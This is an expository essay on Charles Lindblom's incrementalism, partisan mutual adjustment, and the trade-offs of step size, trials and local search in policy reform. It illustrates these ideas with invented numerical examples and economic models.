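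Lindblom also had a political reason for staying close to present policy. He argued in *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012) that American parties agreed on fundamentals and differed over details, such as how much to pay the unemployed, so an official who studied radical alternatives would be wasting his time. *Assessing incrementalism* argues that Lindblom exaggerated this consensus, even for the period, and cites the deep disagreements over race and equality. He may have meant only that Americans agreed on constitutional rules, but he never made that clear. If Americans disagreed on more than he thought, some of the options he called irrelevant had many supporters.

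### Doing with less theory

Lindblom thought that comparison could often take the place of theory. In *Succession of Comparisons (5b)*, he writes that nobody can say how schools, housing, jobs, race relations and policing together affect juvenile delinquency without a better theory than scholars have produced. But an official choosing between two procedures for juvenile courts can look at what happened after earlier changes in procedure. Lindblom complained that theory is "greedy for facts" and also too imprecise for such choices. Economists could predict that an economy without money or prices would waste resources, but officials had no need for that prediction, and economists could not predict the effects of restricting business mergers.

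Lindblom's official still uses a kind of theory. In a passage quoted in *Assessing incrementalism*, Dahl and Lindblom wrote in 1953 that a successful policy-maker works with "good theory that is inexplicit, inarticulate, and mostly unconscious". An official's knowledge also depends on the sequence of policies he has lived through. In *Successive Comparison as a System* (2012), Lindblom imagines an American and a Swiss discussing antitrust policy and failing to understand each other, because each has organized his knowledge around his own country's past steps. Lindblom advised officials to seek out analysts with experience of a different sequence.

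Lindblom's inflation example later showed a weakness in relying on past steps. In the 1960s, many economists read the historical record as showing a fairly stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and Lindblom's official relies on such a trade-off when he compares two interest rates. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from theory that it would disappear once people expected inflation and built it into their wage demands. In the 1970s, American inflation and unemployment rose together. An official who looked only at past steps would have had little warning, because those steps had changed what people expected. He would have noticed the failure afterwards by comparing results with predictions, but Friedman and Phelps had predicted it from theory. Lindblom did allow that theory was more adequate in monetary policy than elsewhere, so the case weakens his example more than his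 general argument.

### What Lindblom clarified in 1979

Twenty years later, in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", Lindblom separated several things that people had been calling incrementalism. Simple incremental analysis is analysis that considers only policies slightly different from the present one. Disjointed incrementalism, the fuller method he had named in 1963, has six stratagems, or deliberate shortcuts. In the inflation case, they would look like this:

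1. The official considers only a few fairly familiar policies, such as small changes in interest rates.
2. He works out what he wants and what each policy would do at the same time.
3. He concentrates on the ills he wants to remedy, such as rising rents, more than on any picture of an ideal economy.
4. He tries something, looks for errors and tries again.
5. He explores only some of the important consequences.
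6. He leaves much of the analysis to other participants, each of whom has an interest to defend.

The stratagems support one another. An official who ignores important consequences is reckless if he works alone and decides once and for all, but much less so if other people study what he ignored and he will revise the policy next year anyway. Showing that comparing small changes is a poor method by itself is therefore not enough to refute disjointed incrementalism. The method is "disjointed" because different people analyse different parts of the problem in different places, and nobody combines their analyses into a single study.

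Lindblom's widest category was strategic analysis, the use of any thoughtfully chosen set of shortcuts to simplify a complex problem. Disjointed incrementalism is one form of it, but some other forms don't involve small steps. For example, a health ministry might study only the two most common causes of infant death and then propose an entirely new maternity service. The ministry would be simplifying the problem deliberately, as Lindblom wanted, but proposing a large change from present policy. *Incrementalism* finds that people who use his shortcuts today often combine them with optimization, the calculation of a best option, which he associated with the synoptic method.

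All of these are ways of thinking about policy, whereas incremental politics means political change by small steps, however much thought went into them. A finance ministry might spend two years building an exhaustive model of the economy before changing one tax by half a percentage point, and a president might nationalise the banks after comparing two options overnight. Lindblom defended incremental politics partly by arguing that frequent small steps can change a country faster than rare large ones.

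Limited knowledge does not by itself make people cautious. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that politicians who know little may still gamble on a large change to look decisive or win re-election. Lindblom attributed much of the pressure towards small steps to the many competing interests, each able to obstruct change.

### How watchdogs coordinate policy

Lindblom called the way these interests deal with one another partisan mutual adjustment, in which many independent participants coordinate by responding to each other without a central planner. He wrote in 1979 that the resulting policies are "better described as happening than as decided upon". The idea rests on a belief that recurs in Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action*, that nobody can more than partly understand a complex situation. If so, coordination that depended on one person understanding everything would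 never happen.

Suppose the official considers only prices and jobs and announces the full-point rise in interest rates. The housing agency, whose job is to watch builders, notices that they can no longer afford to borrow. A farm group works out what its members will pay for spring loans, and a school board finds that its new building has become too expensive. Each notices little beyond the consequence it cares about. The housing agency asks for a larger subsidy, the farm group lobbies for cheaper credit, and the school board postpones its building for a year. In response, the official may settle for the half-point rise, and the others then adjust to that. The outcome reflects effects on housing, farming and schools that the official had not considered, even though nobody calculated the total effect.

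In *Relevance as Well as Realism*, Lindblom calls such groups watchdogs. He notes that they can repair damage done by another agency, or foresee and prevent it. They don't have to negotiate or even communicate, and the school board in the example never speaks to the official. Small steps make it easier for a group to guess what another will do next and to repair any harm. Each group's narrow focus also helps, because people who care about one thing are unlikely to forget it.

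Several watchdog groups are more likely than one analyst to notice a policy's harms if they look independently. An analyst with a 40 per cent chance of noticing a particular harm will miss it 60 per cent of the time. Five independent groups with the same chance would all miss it only about 8 per cent of the time. But if all five rely on the same faulty unemployment figures, they may miss the harm together, and the other four groups add almost nothing to the first.

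*Assessing incrementalism* objects that Lindblom pictured the participants as billiard balls, affecting one another only by collision. Modern campaigners, researchers and agencies form networks, share information and plan together. The Climate Action Network, for example, had 450 member organisations and pressed for large changes. Sharing information may help people notice harms, but it also makes their mistakes less independent. Groups that plan together can push for large steps as well as block them.

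Noticing a harm is also easier than coordinating a response to it. The housing agency's larger subsidy puts more money into the economy, which may push prices up again and lead the official to raise interest rates once more. Each has responded sensibly to the other, but both may end up worse off. Lindblom's model for coordination without a planner was the market, where millions of people adjust to prices and produce a result none of them designed. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he counted the market among processes of "spontaneous mutual adjustment" and thought it had great merits and very serious shortcomings. Mutual adjustment in politics has no signal as simple as a price, so a housing agency may have no quick way of learning how much its subsidy harms everyone else. Lindblom claimed only that mutual adjustment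 will often take account of more interests than one central group could, and he offered examples rather than measurements.

### Interests without a watchdog

Lindblom wrote in 1959 that almost every interest in American society had its watchdog, but he did not claim that every watchdog was powerful enough. He also accepted that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could act to protect it, or despite the other agency's efforts. Some interests have no defender at all, such as those of future generations, who cannot form a pressure group.

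Even a large group of living people may fail to defend its interests. Suppose that a banking rule costs five million small savers $30 a year each and brings 20 banks $5 million each. The savers lose $150 million and the banks gain $100 million, so the country is worse off. But each bank has reason to hire a lobbyist, and hardly any saver will give up an afternoon for $30. An official who takes the savers' silence as a sign that nobody objects will conclude that the rule is a success.

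According to *Assessing incrementalism*, partisan mutual adjustment therefore works best when a fairly large number of participants have roughly similar resources and access to decisions, and are willing to lose one round because they expect another. Where resources are very unequal, the participants still adjust to one another, but the weak do most of the adjusting. Mutual adjustment doesn't guarantee small steps either. Factions in the Chinese Communist Party constantly compete for position, yet the Party can still make sweeping decisions.

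Lindblom's main example in 1959 was the distribution of income. He pointed out that no part of the American government oversaw it, but argued that a policy emerged anyway as farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and many agencies adjusted to one another. Problems that one of them neglected became central for another. By 1979, he counted the distribution of income and wealth among the grand issues that mostly stay off the political agenda, and he blamed the power of business more than any general agreement. This was a large concession, since farm groups and unions may have bargained over many particular incomes without anyone being able to challenge the overall distribution. He still thought that mutual adjustment worked on ordinary questions, where powerful elites have less influence.

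In *Inquiry and Change* (1990), Lindblom went further and argued that elites, mainly in business, benefit from a "patterned impairment" of ordinary people's thinking and encourage it. If he was right, some people will not defend their interests because they have never learned to recognize them, and giving them money or a seat on a committee will not be enough. When powerful people keep an issue off the agenda, usually nothing changes. According to *Lindblom's lament*, he paid very little attention to this possibility.

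A central analyst would not necessarily serve the savers better, since he works for the same government and hears from the same lobbyists. But his minister could order him to count their losses, and in a system of pure mutual adjustment nobody has that duty. A government can assign it to someone, for example by paying a consumer advocate to speak for small savers. In *Successive Comparison as a System*, Lindblom suggested a milder remedy, that agencies recruit people from different professions, social classes and regions so that one part of an agency can act as watchdog for another. Much of the organization theory of the time praised shared values instead.

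### Accidental and deliberate omissions

Lindblom's best-known defence of his method is that every analysis leaves things out, so analysts can only choose how to do so. In *Relevance as Well as Realism*, he calls the omissions of the root method "accidental, unsystematic, and not defensible by any argument so far developed", and those of his own branch method "deliberate, systematic, and defensible". He restated the contrast in 1979 as a choice between accidental and designed incompleteness.

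Lindblom had good reason to say that nobody can analyze a policy completely. *Incrementalism* judges that his critique of the synoptic method has held up well, and the evidence for limits on individual thinking has grown stronger since 1959. But people who aim at a comprehensive analysis can still choose what to leave out. A team studying the soil bank could make rough estimates of 50 consequences, study the five largest in detail, and publish a list of everything it ignored. This is strategic analysis by Lindblom's 1979 definitions, so he could fairly say the team was following his approach. But his advice is then only to plan what to leave out, which is sensible but gives no special support to small steps.

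Officials using the branch method can omit things by accident too. An official may deliberately ignore the soil bank's effect on family ties, but he will also miss problems he has never heard of. The drafters of the housing benefit rule didn't think of late payslips, and a one-district trial would not have changed that. History also determines which policies count as nearby. Lindblom admitted that officials may overlook excellent policies only because past steps do not suggest them. A government can get stuck at a local optimum this way. Lindblom also wrote that policies made by his method would go on being "as foolish as they are wise".

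A deliberate omission isn't necessarily defensible. An official can reasonably ignore small savers if another agency looks after them, but not just because they never complain. As a fallback, Lindblom argued that even random omissions might produce more intelligent policies than a futile attempt to cover everything, but he gave no evidence for this. His stronger argument depends on there being watchdogs for the neglected interests, which an official can check. The University of Utah page recommends building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start. The official could also list each consequence he has decided to ignore, who is likely to notice it, and whether that person has the power to make him change the policy.

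## How step size, frequency and delay determine the damage

A watchdog with the power to change a policy still needs time to notice that something is wrong, and the mistake spreads in the meantime. How far it spreads depends on how fast the policy is changing. Lindblom remarked in 1979 that the speed of change is the size of each step multiplied by the frequency of the steps. Multiplying that speed by the feedback delay gives a rough estimate of how many people a mistake reaches before someone stops it:

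people reached = the smaller of N and (step size × frequency × feedback delay)

N, the whole population, sets an upper limit. The formula is only an illustration, and Lindblom never wrote it down. It assumes that the steps are equal and evenly spaced, that the mistake affects everyone the new policy covers, and that step size doesn't change how long people take to notice the mistake.

Suppose a city pays a benefit to 100,000 households and is moving them to a new payment system that underpays everyone because of a programming error. If the city moves 1,000 households a month and fixes the error after three months, it underpays 3,000 households. If it moves them all on the first day, it underpays all 100,000.

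The gap is wider in payments than in households. With monthly batches, 1,000 households receive three short payments, another 1,000 receive two and the last 1,000 receive one, for a total of 6,000. Moving everyone at once produces 300,000. If the city takes six months to stop the error, the monthly batches produce 21,000 short payments, three and a half times as many, because new households keep joining while the early ones continue to lose money.

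Small steps stop limiting the damage when an error takes long enough to show. At 1,000 households a month, the city needs 100 months, or just over eight years, to move everyone, so an error that stays hidden that long reaches the entire population. Few payment errors would stay hidden that long, but a change in how schools teach reading might do harm that shows up only in adult earnings. Small steps also delay the benefits if the new system is an improvement, since the last households wait more than eight years for it.

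### Time to look between steps

By Lindblom's measure, one step of 12,000 households a year is as fast as twelve monthly steps of 1,000, but a mistake in the yearly step can reach more households before the city stops it. If the city takes three months to stop an error, the monthly steps reach 3,000 households, while the yearly step reaches all 12,000 on the first day. The formula gives 3,000 for both schedules, which is wrong for the yearly step because nobody can stop a step halfway through. It works only when steps come more often than feedback. If the delay is three years, both schedules reach 36,000 households, and the smaller steps no longer have an advantage.

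The city can do better than either schedule by waiting for results before it expands. It could move 1,000 households, another 10,000 three months later, and the remaining 89,000 three months after that. This plan takes six months instead of more than eight years, and an error that shows up within three months reaches only 1,000 households. But an error that takes a year to appear reaches all 100,000, whereas steady monthly steps would have limited it to 12,000. The city therefore has to guess how long the worst errors take to appear, which is hardest for errors nobody has thought of.

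### What a trial is worth

Before a reform starts, officials can estimate how much the option to stop early is worth. If a reform is equally likely to bring a country 10 units of benefit or 12 units of harm, adopting it everywhere is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average, so a government with no chance to reverse the decision should not adopt it. If the government can instead try the reform on a tenth of the country and extend it only if it works, a success still brings 10 in the end, but a failure loses only 1.2. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 4.4 on average.

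The improvement of 5.4 comes entirely from being able to stop. A government that started with a tenth of the country and then extended the reform regardless of the results would be back at −1. Trials also make it reasonable to try reforms that are unlikely to succeed. Adopting this reform everywhere does more good than harm on average only if its chance of success is above about 55 per cent, but a trial does so above 11 per cent.

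Waiting can also do harm. If the problem causes losses of more than 5.4 while the trial runs, the government should act at once, even though acting at once loses 1 on average. This assumes that the losses come from the problem itself, as with an epidemic that grows while the government waits, so that doing nothing would lose at least as much. If the losses come from running the trial, the government should drop the reform once they exceed 4.4, because the trial is then worth less than zero, which is the value of doing nothing.

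In practice nobody knows that the odds are even. Erbas (2002), in *Primeron Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, calls this ambiguity, meaning that people lack the information to assign probabilities to the outcomes of rare events such as major reforms. If officials can say only that the chance of success lies between 30 and 70 per cent, adopting the reform everywhere is worth between −5.4 and 3.4, while the trial is worth between about 2.2 and 6.6. They can recommend the trial without knowing the exact odds. Erbas argues that gradual reform may be better if some reforms are not certain to succeed and the costs of waiting do not outweigh the costs of reversal.

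### Reforms that depend on one another

In the trial, a government can cut a reform into tenths. But many reforms come in packages, and a country may learn little from freeing prices while the state still owns every firm. Dewatripont and Roland (1995) studied this difficulty in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, using a model of large-scale reform that drew on Eastern Europe's move away from central planning.

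*On the speed of economic reform* (Merlevede and Schoors, 2005) describes a government that can introduce two reforms together, in a "big bang", or one after the other. Each reform needs the other, so having only one is costly. The speed of reform affects the costs along the way, but not the value of the reforms once both are in place. The government does not know beforehand whether the package will suit the country.

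If the government knew whether a reform package was good, it would have no reason to go slowly. It would reject a bad package and introduce a good one all at once. When it doesn't know, the best pace depends on the cost of reversal. If reversal is free, the big bang is best, because the government can experiment at full scale and lose nothing. If reversal is costly and the government might turn back early, gradual reform should be better.

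An invented example shows why. Suppose good and bad packages are equally likely, and a good one is worth 10. A government that finds its package is bad will undo it. Undoing both reforms means a loss of 6, undoing only the first means a loss of 2, and living for a while with only the first means a loss of 1.

| Situation | Both at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal is costly and the first reform shows whether the package is good | 2 | 3 |
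| Reversal is costly and the first reform shows nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Reversal is free | 5 | 4 |

In the middle row, the government pays for a period of partial reform, learns nothing from it, and then takes the same gamble it could have taken at the start. With these numbers, introducing the first reform alone is worthwhile only if it reveals the truth more than half the time. The training course that hardly helped single parents until they also had childcare is a first reform that reveals too little.

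Dewatripont and Roland also find that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that a government should order its reforms so that the early ones create supporters for the later ones. This is sensible advice for a government that is sure of its package, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about reversal. People who have gained from the first reform will defend the programme whether or not it is working, which makes it harder to reverse if it fails.

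Merlevede and Schoors used data from 25 formerly communist countries to try to work out how likely a reversal must be before slow reform is the better choice. They estimated how reform, growth and foreign investment affect one another, then simulated an average country that reforms quickly or slowly and slips back part of the way. In the simulations, a government that cares only about output at the end of the transition should reform slowly if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above roughly 41 to 52 per cent, depending on the year in which it expects one. If the government also counts output along the way, the range falls to 22 to 31 per cent. Reversals occurred in 12 of the 25 countries, and they conclude that the case for gradual reform is relatively strong.

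That comparison is loose, because the 12 countries include any that reversed course in any year, while the thresholds apply to a reversal in one early year, when rapid reformers have much more to lose. The simulations also give both strategies the same chance of a reversal. The economist Anne Krueger has argued that slow reform gives its opponents time to organise. If she is right, slow reform makes a reversal less damaging but more likely.

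The simulations also suggest a reason to be suspicious of politicians who prefer small steps. Rapid reform lowers output at first, so a politician who faces an election before the gains arrive will choose gradual reform even with no risk of reversal, and may have no interest in learning from it.

### Harm that spreads or stays

A trial on a tenth of the country limits the damage to about a tenth only if the harm stays in the trial area. Suppose the reform releases an insect to eat a crop pest, but the insect also eats the crop. It will spread beyond the trial district. If a failed trial does the full harm of 12, the trial is worth −1, the same as releasing the insect everywhere. Partial containment still helps, because the trial is better than doing nothing as long as a failure does harm of less than 10.

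When a government cannot contain the harm, it may do better to wait for information from somewhere else. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper by the economist Ben Bernanke, gives the rule for a firm deciding when to make an investment that it cannot undo. The firm should go ahead only when delay costs more than the information it expects to gain by waiting. A government can apply the same rule if a neighbouring country is about to release the insect. Waiting for the neighbour's result is worth 5, because the government will copy a success and lose nothing on a failure. (This assumes similar farms, and an insect that respects borders.)

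Uncertainty makes the trial more valuable, just as it makes waiting more valuable in Bernanke's account. If the reform could gain 20 or lose 22, adopting it everywhere would still be worth −1, but a trial on a tenth of the country would be worth 8.9 instead of 4.4. Larger stakes are therefore a reason to test more, provided the government can still contain a failure.

Some harm builds up from steps that are each too small to notice. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) discuss risks from repeated exposure, such as low doses of radiation, where past exposure continues to matter while scientists are still learning how dangerous it is. They find that existing theory does not offer satisfactory rules for such cases. Suppose a regulator lets a factory discharge one tonne of a lasting chemical into a lake in the first year, two in the second, and so on. By the tenth year the lake holds 55 tonnes.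 If people living nearby then start to fall ill, the regulator can immediately reverse its latest increase, but that only cuts the annual discharge from ten tonnes to nine. Even a complete ban leaves the 55 tonnes in the lake, so the regulator needed to watch the total from the start, even though each permit was a small and reversible step.

### Trials that mislead

So far we have assumed that the trial always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that it is right only 80 per cent of the time, and that a government which wrongly scraps a good reform ends up with nothing. The value of the trial falls from 4.4 to about 2.3, mostly because the government sometimes extends a bad reform to the whole country. If the trial is right less than about 58 per cent of the time, the government would do better not to try the reform at all. If officials give the trial district their best staff, so that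 any reform looks good there, running the trial is no better than adopting the reform without one.

Chance also affects the results of small trials more. A reform that raises yearly evictions from 2 to 3 per cent will cause about one extra eviction among 100 households, which nobody could distinguish from chance, but about 100 among 10,000 households, which officials should notice. An agency that halves its trial to protect people may need much longer to detect the harm, so step size and feedback delay are not really independent, contrary to the formula's assumption.

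Li and Wang (2025), in *The Optimality of Gradualism in Economies with Financial Markets*, conclude the opposite, that smaller steps give more precise information. In their model, a government wants its policy to match the economy's underlying productivity, which it cannot observe directly and must infer from the value of firms and prices in financial markets. A larger policy step magnifies random differences in firms' costs and in demand for their products, which makes productivity harder to infer. The government therefore takes a smaller step than its best guess about productivity would justify, to learn more for its next decision.

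The disagreement comes from what the government is trying to measure. In the model, productivity affects what firms produce whatever the government does, so a smaller step reduces the noise without weakening the signal. Officials who run an eviction trial want to measure the effect of the policy itself, which shrinks along with the step. Most of the reforms that Popper and Lindblom discussed are like the eviction trial, so a step can be too small to learn from.

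People may also change their behaviour because they expect further steps. Li and Wang cite the economist Sweder van Wijnbergen's argument that gradual price reform encourages speculation. If shopkeepers know that the official price of flour will rise a little every month, they have reason to hold flour back, which worsens the shortage the reform was supposed to end. The slow timetable would then have caused the failure that officials saw in the early months.

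Expectations can even remove the reason for small steps. In an earlier model by Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues, firms with access to financial markets invest before the government acts. After that, holding back would not help the government learn more, so it follows its best guess. The firms expect this and do not believe any promise to go slowly. Li and Wang revise the model so that policy affects demand after firms have invested and the government learns from market prices, which restores the case for small steps. Both results are theoretical, and which one fits a real country depends on whether its government can still influence the evidence when it chooses a policy.

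### No magic size

None of these calculations yields a step size that is right for every policy. In *On Change* (1979), M. A. H. Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who had applied Lindblom's ideas to government budgets, argue that there is "no magic size for an increment" and that a budget is incremental when it changes regularly from year to year. By this definition, a fire service's budget that grows by 12 per cent every year is incremental. A museum's budget that grows by 2 per cent for ten years and then by 5 per cent has departed from the pattern, even though all its increases are much smaller than the fire service's. Irregular changes interested Dempster and Wildavsky because they may show that something in the budget process has changed. They accepted that other meanings of "incremental" suit other purposes.

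Their argument is about how to define and detect incremental budgeting, not about how large a step a government can safely take. A bad programme that grows by 12 per cent every year grows regularly, but it does more harm each year. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) write that the incremental model, as a description of budgeting, did not survive the theoretical, methodological and empirical criticism it received, some of which concerned the models that Wildavsky and Dempster had built with Otto Davis. This is evidence against Lindblom's description of how governments work, but it does not count against his advice to them.

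In the formula, a safe pace depends on the feedback delay, which supports the phrase about magic size for a different reason. A city willing to expose at most 3,000 households to an error can move 1,000 a month to the new payment system if it stops errors within three months, but only 250 a month if it needs a year. At 250 a month, the system would take 33 years to reach everyone. (Software that changes thousands of cases a minute would reach the same limit before anyone had read the first complaint.) Rather than cut its steps any further, a city in this position would probably do better to spend money on finding errors sooner, by checking a sample of payments every week or staffing a telephone line for households.

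## When searching nearby misses a better policy

A government that considers only small changes to its current policies may improve steadily and then stop well short of the best it could do. For example, a city that catches every payment error within a week can still have a poor benefit system. Its checks show whether the present system works as intended, but not whether a very different one would work better.

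Suppose nine possible policies are arranged in a row, each slightly different from its neighbors, and each has a number for its value to the public.

| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A government starts at the first policy and moves only to a better neighbour. It moves from a policy worth 2 to one worth 4, then to the third, worth 5, and stops there because the neighbours are worth only 4 and 3. It never finds the eighth policy, which is worth 9. The third policy is a local optimum, better than every similar policy but worse than some very different one. To find an improvement from there, the government would have to look four places away.

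The government could also go through the dip, as Alexander suggested. If it spends a year on each policy, it loses 7 points over three years compared with keeping its current policy, and comes out ahead only in the sixth year.

Lindblom conceded in 1959 that searching only among policies close to the current one can miss a better policy. How much this matters depends on how often worse policies lie between the current policy and a better one, and on whether officials who consider very different policies can recognize a good one.

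### Does it pay to stay close?

Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford, complained in *Bounded Rationality and Politics* (2010) that his colleagues had quoted Lindblom too much and reworked his ideas too little. He had already put Lindblom's argument into mathematical form in *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995). In each period of his model, a policy-maker with limited abilities chooses between the status quo and one alternative that comes from outside.

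In the model, repeated attempts at the same problem help, and so does having several decision-makers work on it, if policies in different fields do not conflict or conflict only in certain ways. These are two of Lindblom's less controversial claims. For example, suppose that 30 per cent of alternatives are improvements and that officials always recognize an improvement. One official making five attempts has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one, and two officials making five attempts each have a 97 per cent chance.

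Bendor found that other realistic kinds of conflict undo both advantages. Suppose every reform that gains the transport ministry 2 points sets the housing ministry back 3, and vice versa. Each time both ministries get a reform through, both end up 1 point worse off. More attempts and more officials then only speed up the decline.

Bendor found even less support for Lindblom's best-known claim, that officials do better by searching close to present policy, and concluded that it is invalid in many plausible settings. An invented example shows how it can fail. Nearby policies are equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than the present one, and officials judge them correctly 90 per cent of the time. Distant policies are equally likely to be 10 points better or worse, and officials judge them correctly only 70 per cent of the time. If officials adopt whatever looks like an improvement,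 a nearby alternative gains 0.4 points on average and a distant one gains 2. Distant policies do better on average, despite the more frequent errors, because their possible gains are ten times as large.

The answer changes if most distant policies are bad. If only one in ten is an improvement, considering a distant alternative loses 2 points on average, and officials would have to judge correctly about 94 per cent of the time to do better than they would by considering a nearby one. Someone who defends local search therefore has to show that people understand distant policies poorly, and also that good ones are rare or that mistakes about them are hard to undo.

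The searcher also has to decide when to stop. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who developed the idea that people's reasoning is limited, argued that people stop at the first option that meets some standard, which he called satisficing. In his book, Bendor points out that scholars have mostly noticed the danger of setting the standard too low, but it can also be too high. An official who settles for 5 stops at the third policy in the row, while one who insists on 10 keeps looking forever. The best rule is to weigh the likely gain from another look against the time, money and effort it would take.

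### Large steps first, small steps later

Even people who weigh those costs correctly can stop too early. *Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2008), a working paper on trial and error in elections, models voters without the mental limits that Simon described. Policies lie along a line, and nobody knows a policy's outcome until a government tries it. Moving along the line changes the outcome in a predictable direction on average, but the path is jagged, so a reform can make matters worse. (The path is a Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a particle jostled at random.) Each trial reveals one point on the path and hints at the points around it. Two candidates compete by offering policies, and both end up offering the one that the median voter (the voter in the middle) likes best.

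This voter dislikes both missing the target and taking risks. His expected loss is the square of the expected miss, plus the variance, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. In Callander's simulations, each unit of policy change moves the outcome by 1 on average and adds 4 to the variance. Suppose inflation is 10 points above the voter's target. A step of size *d* towards tighter money then gives him an expected loss of

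(10 − *d*)² + 4*d*

If nothing changes, the loss is 100. A step of 10, straight to the target, cuts it to 40, and a step of 8 cuts it to 36, the lowest possible. The candidates therefore offer a very large change that stops a little short of the target. The best first step is larger the further inflation is from the target. If inflation were only 2 points too high, any step would add more risk than it was worth, and the candidates would leave the policy alone.

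The steps shrink once a government has overshot. If the step of 8 leaves inflation 6 points below target, voters know one policy that is too loose and another that is too tight, and the next attempt lies between them. Here the best choice is to move back by about 2.9 units. Later steps stay within a narrowing range, and voters become less willing to settle for a near miss. When the starting policy is bad enough, small steps are therefore good advice only late in the search.

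The search can also stop at a poor policy. Suppose inflation begins 3 points above target. The best step is 1 unit, which should reduce the gap to 2 points, but the gap grows to 4 instead. Voters then return to the original policy, because it has a certain loss of 9, while another experiment has an expected loss of 12. Since they learn nothing from repeating a known policy, they face the same choice at every later election and never experiment again. With these numbers, the first step leads to this outcome about 27 per cent of the time.

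Callander ran 10,000 simulations from each of ten starting points, and search got stuck in 17 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the starting point. Countries that started with a moderately bad outcome often finished with a worse policy than those that started with a terrible one. They were more likely to settle for a barely acceptable policy or go back to their original one.

Callander's voters care only about the next period, so they ignore what later voters would learn from an experiment. He notes that more patient voters can get stuck too if they discount the future at all. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a decision-maker who looks ahead and values information may still stop experimenting before learning the truth.

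Policymakers can also learn more from large steps than from small ones. Callander opens with the Federal Reserve's decision in October 1979 to target growth in the money supply. The results were mixed and the Fed abandoned the policy after three years, but it used what it had learned to design the replacement. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued that the Fed learned so much because the change was so radical.

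Lindblom's defenders, however, can fairly reply that the model's large first step depends on how uncertainty grows with distance. Callander makes the variance grow in proportion to the distance from known policies, and presents this as Lindblom's own intuition. But if officials are unsure how strongly their instrument works, doubling the step doubles the possible error, which quadruples the variance. If the last term in the formula is 4*d*² instead of 4*d*, the best first step shrinks from 8 units to 2. The economist William Brainard made the classic case for this kind of caution in 1967. Uncertainty can therefore favour large or small steps, so officials need some idea of which kind of uncertainty they face.

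The model also assumes that everyone sees the result of a policy clearly and at once. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), which credits Callander with starting this line of research, studies a searcher for whom a lack of success is only weak evidence that an approach is bad. Most reformers are in that position. For example, a training scheme with poor results after a year may be failing or may just be slow.

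### Several searchers at once

When a government is stuck, its opponents have a reason to look elsewhere. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2006) built a model in which the party that wins an election keeps its platform and the losing party searches for a new one. If one platform would beat every other in a majority vote, the governing party eventually adopts it, though a majority can prefer a bad policy. In this model, voters can also rank the platforms put to them, whereas Callander's voters have to guess what an untried policy would do.

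In the published version of his model, Callander (2011) found that politicians' uncertainty about what voters want improves policy over time, a result he calls surprising. This may be because a candidate who misjudges voters may offer an experiment that a well-informed one would have avoided.

Interest groups can push a policy through a period of worse results without intending to, which gives Lindblom's supporters their most interesting reply. Chanda and Yayavaram (2020), in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, simulated policies made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, which allow more than a million combinations. The value of each choice depends on some number of the others, and the more the choices depend on one another, the more local optima there are. *Policies for allocation of information in task-oriented groups* (2019) shows that even small problems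 can have many. It simulated 30 problems with only 12 choices each, where every choice depended on four others, and even the least rugged problem had 31 local optima.

Chanda and Yayavaram divided the 20 choices into four clusters and changed one choice at a time. Their program accepted a change if it helped the other choices in the same cluster, regardless of its effect on the other clusters. Some changes therefore lowered the value of the whole policy, which allowed the search to leave a local optimum that would have stopped an ordinary hill-climbing search. At the end, the program selected the best combination it had reached. They named the method after muddling through.

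Averaged over 10,000 simulated problems, it beat three standard methods when each choice depended on at least eight others, and it ended further from its starting point. On simpler problems, it sometimes missed the few good peaks or took more moves than the other methods without doing any better.

This resembles partisan mutual adjustment, but a real country has to live under every policy it tries, and someone has to remember the best one and restore it. The program could take up to 1,000 steps, and a government taking one a month would need more than 83 years to match that. The program also did better when it could make up to two changes per cluster in a single move, so larger steps have some advantage even in this defence of muddling through.

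Having many searchers helps less if they copy one another. In the simulations of *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving* (2019), members of a large group who imitated the current leader soon became too alike and got stuck at the same local peak. On one very rugged problem, blind search did at least as well as the cooperative methods, whatever the group's size. Countries run a similar risk if they all copy the school system that is most admired at the time.

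In all these models, the value of a policy stays fixed while people search for it. But when two parties adjust to each other, each move changes what is best for the other. Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, studied this situation in the laboratory with a game similar to an example Lindblom had used in 1965. Pairs of players acted as competing firms in a duopoly, each choosing how much to sell, with the price falling as their total sales rose. The players had only the history of their dealings to guide them. Knott and colleagues varied the risk of making a bad decision separately from the uncertainty about where a course of action would lead. They thought earlier writers had left both "complexity" and "limited information" too vague to support clear conclusions.

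A simple version of the game shows why it is a hard case for small steps. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total number of units sold, and production is free. If each firm sells 3 units, each earns 18. One firm tries selling 4 and earns 20, while the other drops to 15. The second firm then also tries 4, and both earn 16. Neither can now do better by changing its sales by one unit. Each firm took a small step that paid off at the time, and both ended up poorer than they began. (Their customers do gain from the lower price.)

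### A rough survey and a close look

In 1967, the American sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a remedy for local search called mixed scanning, which combines a broad, coarse survey of the possibilities with close study of selected areas. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and one that zooms in on areas chosen from the first camera's images.

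In the row of nine policies, an official might make rough estimates for the first, fourth and seventh, which are worth 2, 3 and 7. The seventh looks best, so he studies its neighbours closely and finds the one worth 9. He has looked at five policies instead of nine, and each rough estimate could have been wrong by almost 2 points and the seventh would still have looked best. He can still miss a narrow peak, such as a fifth policy worth 12.

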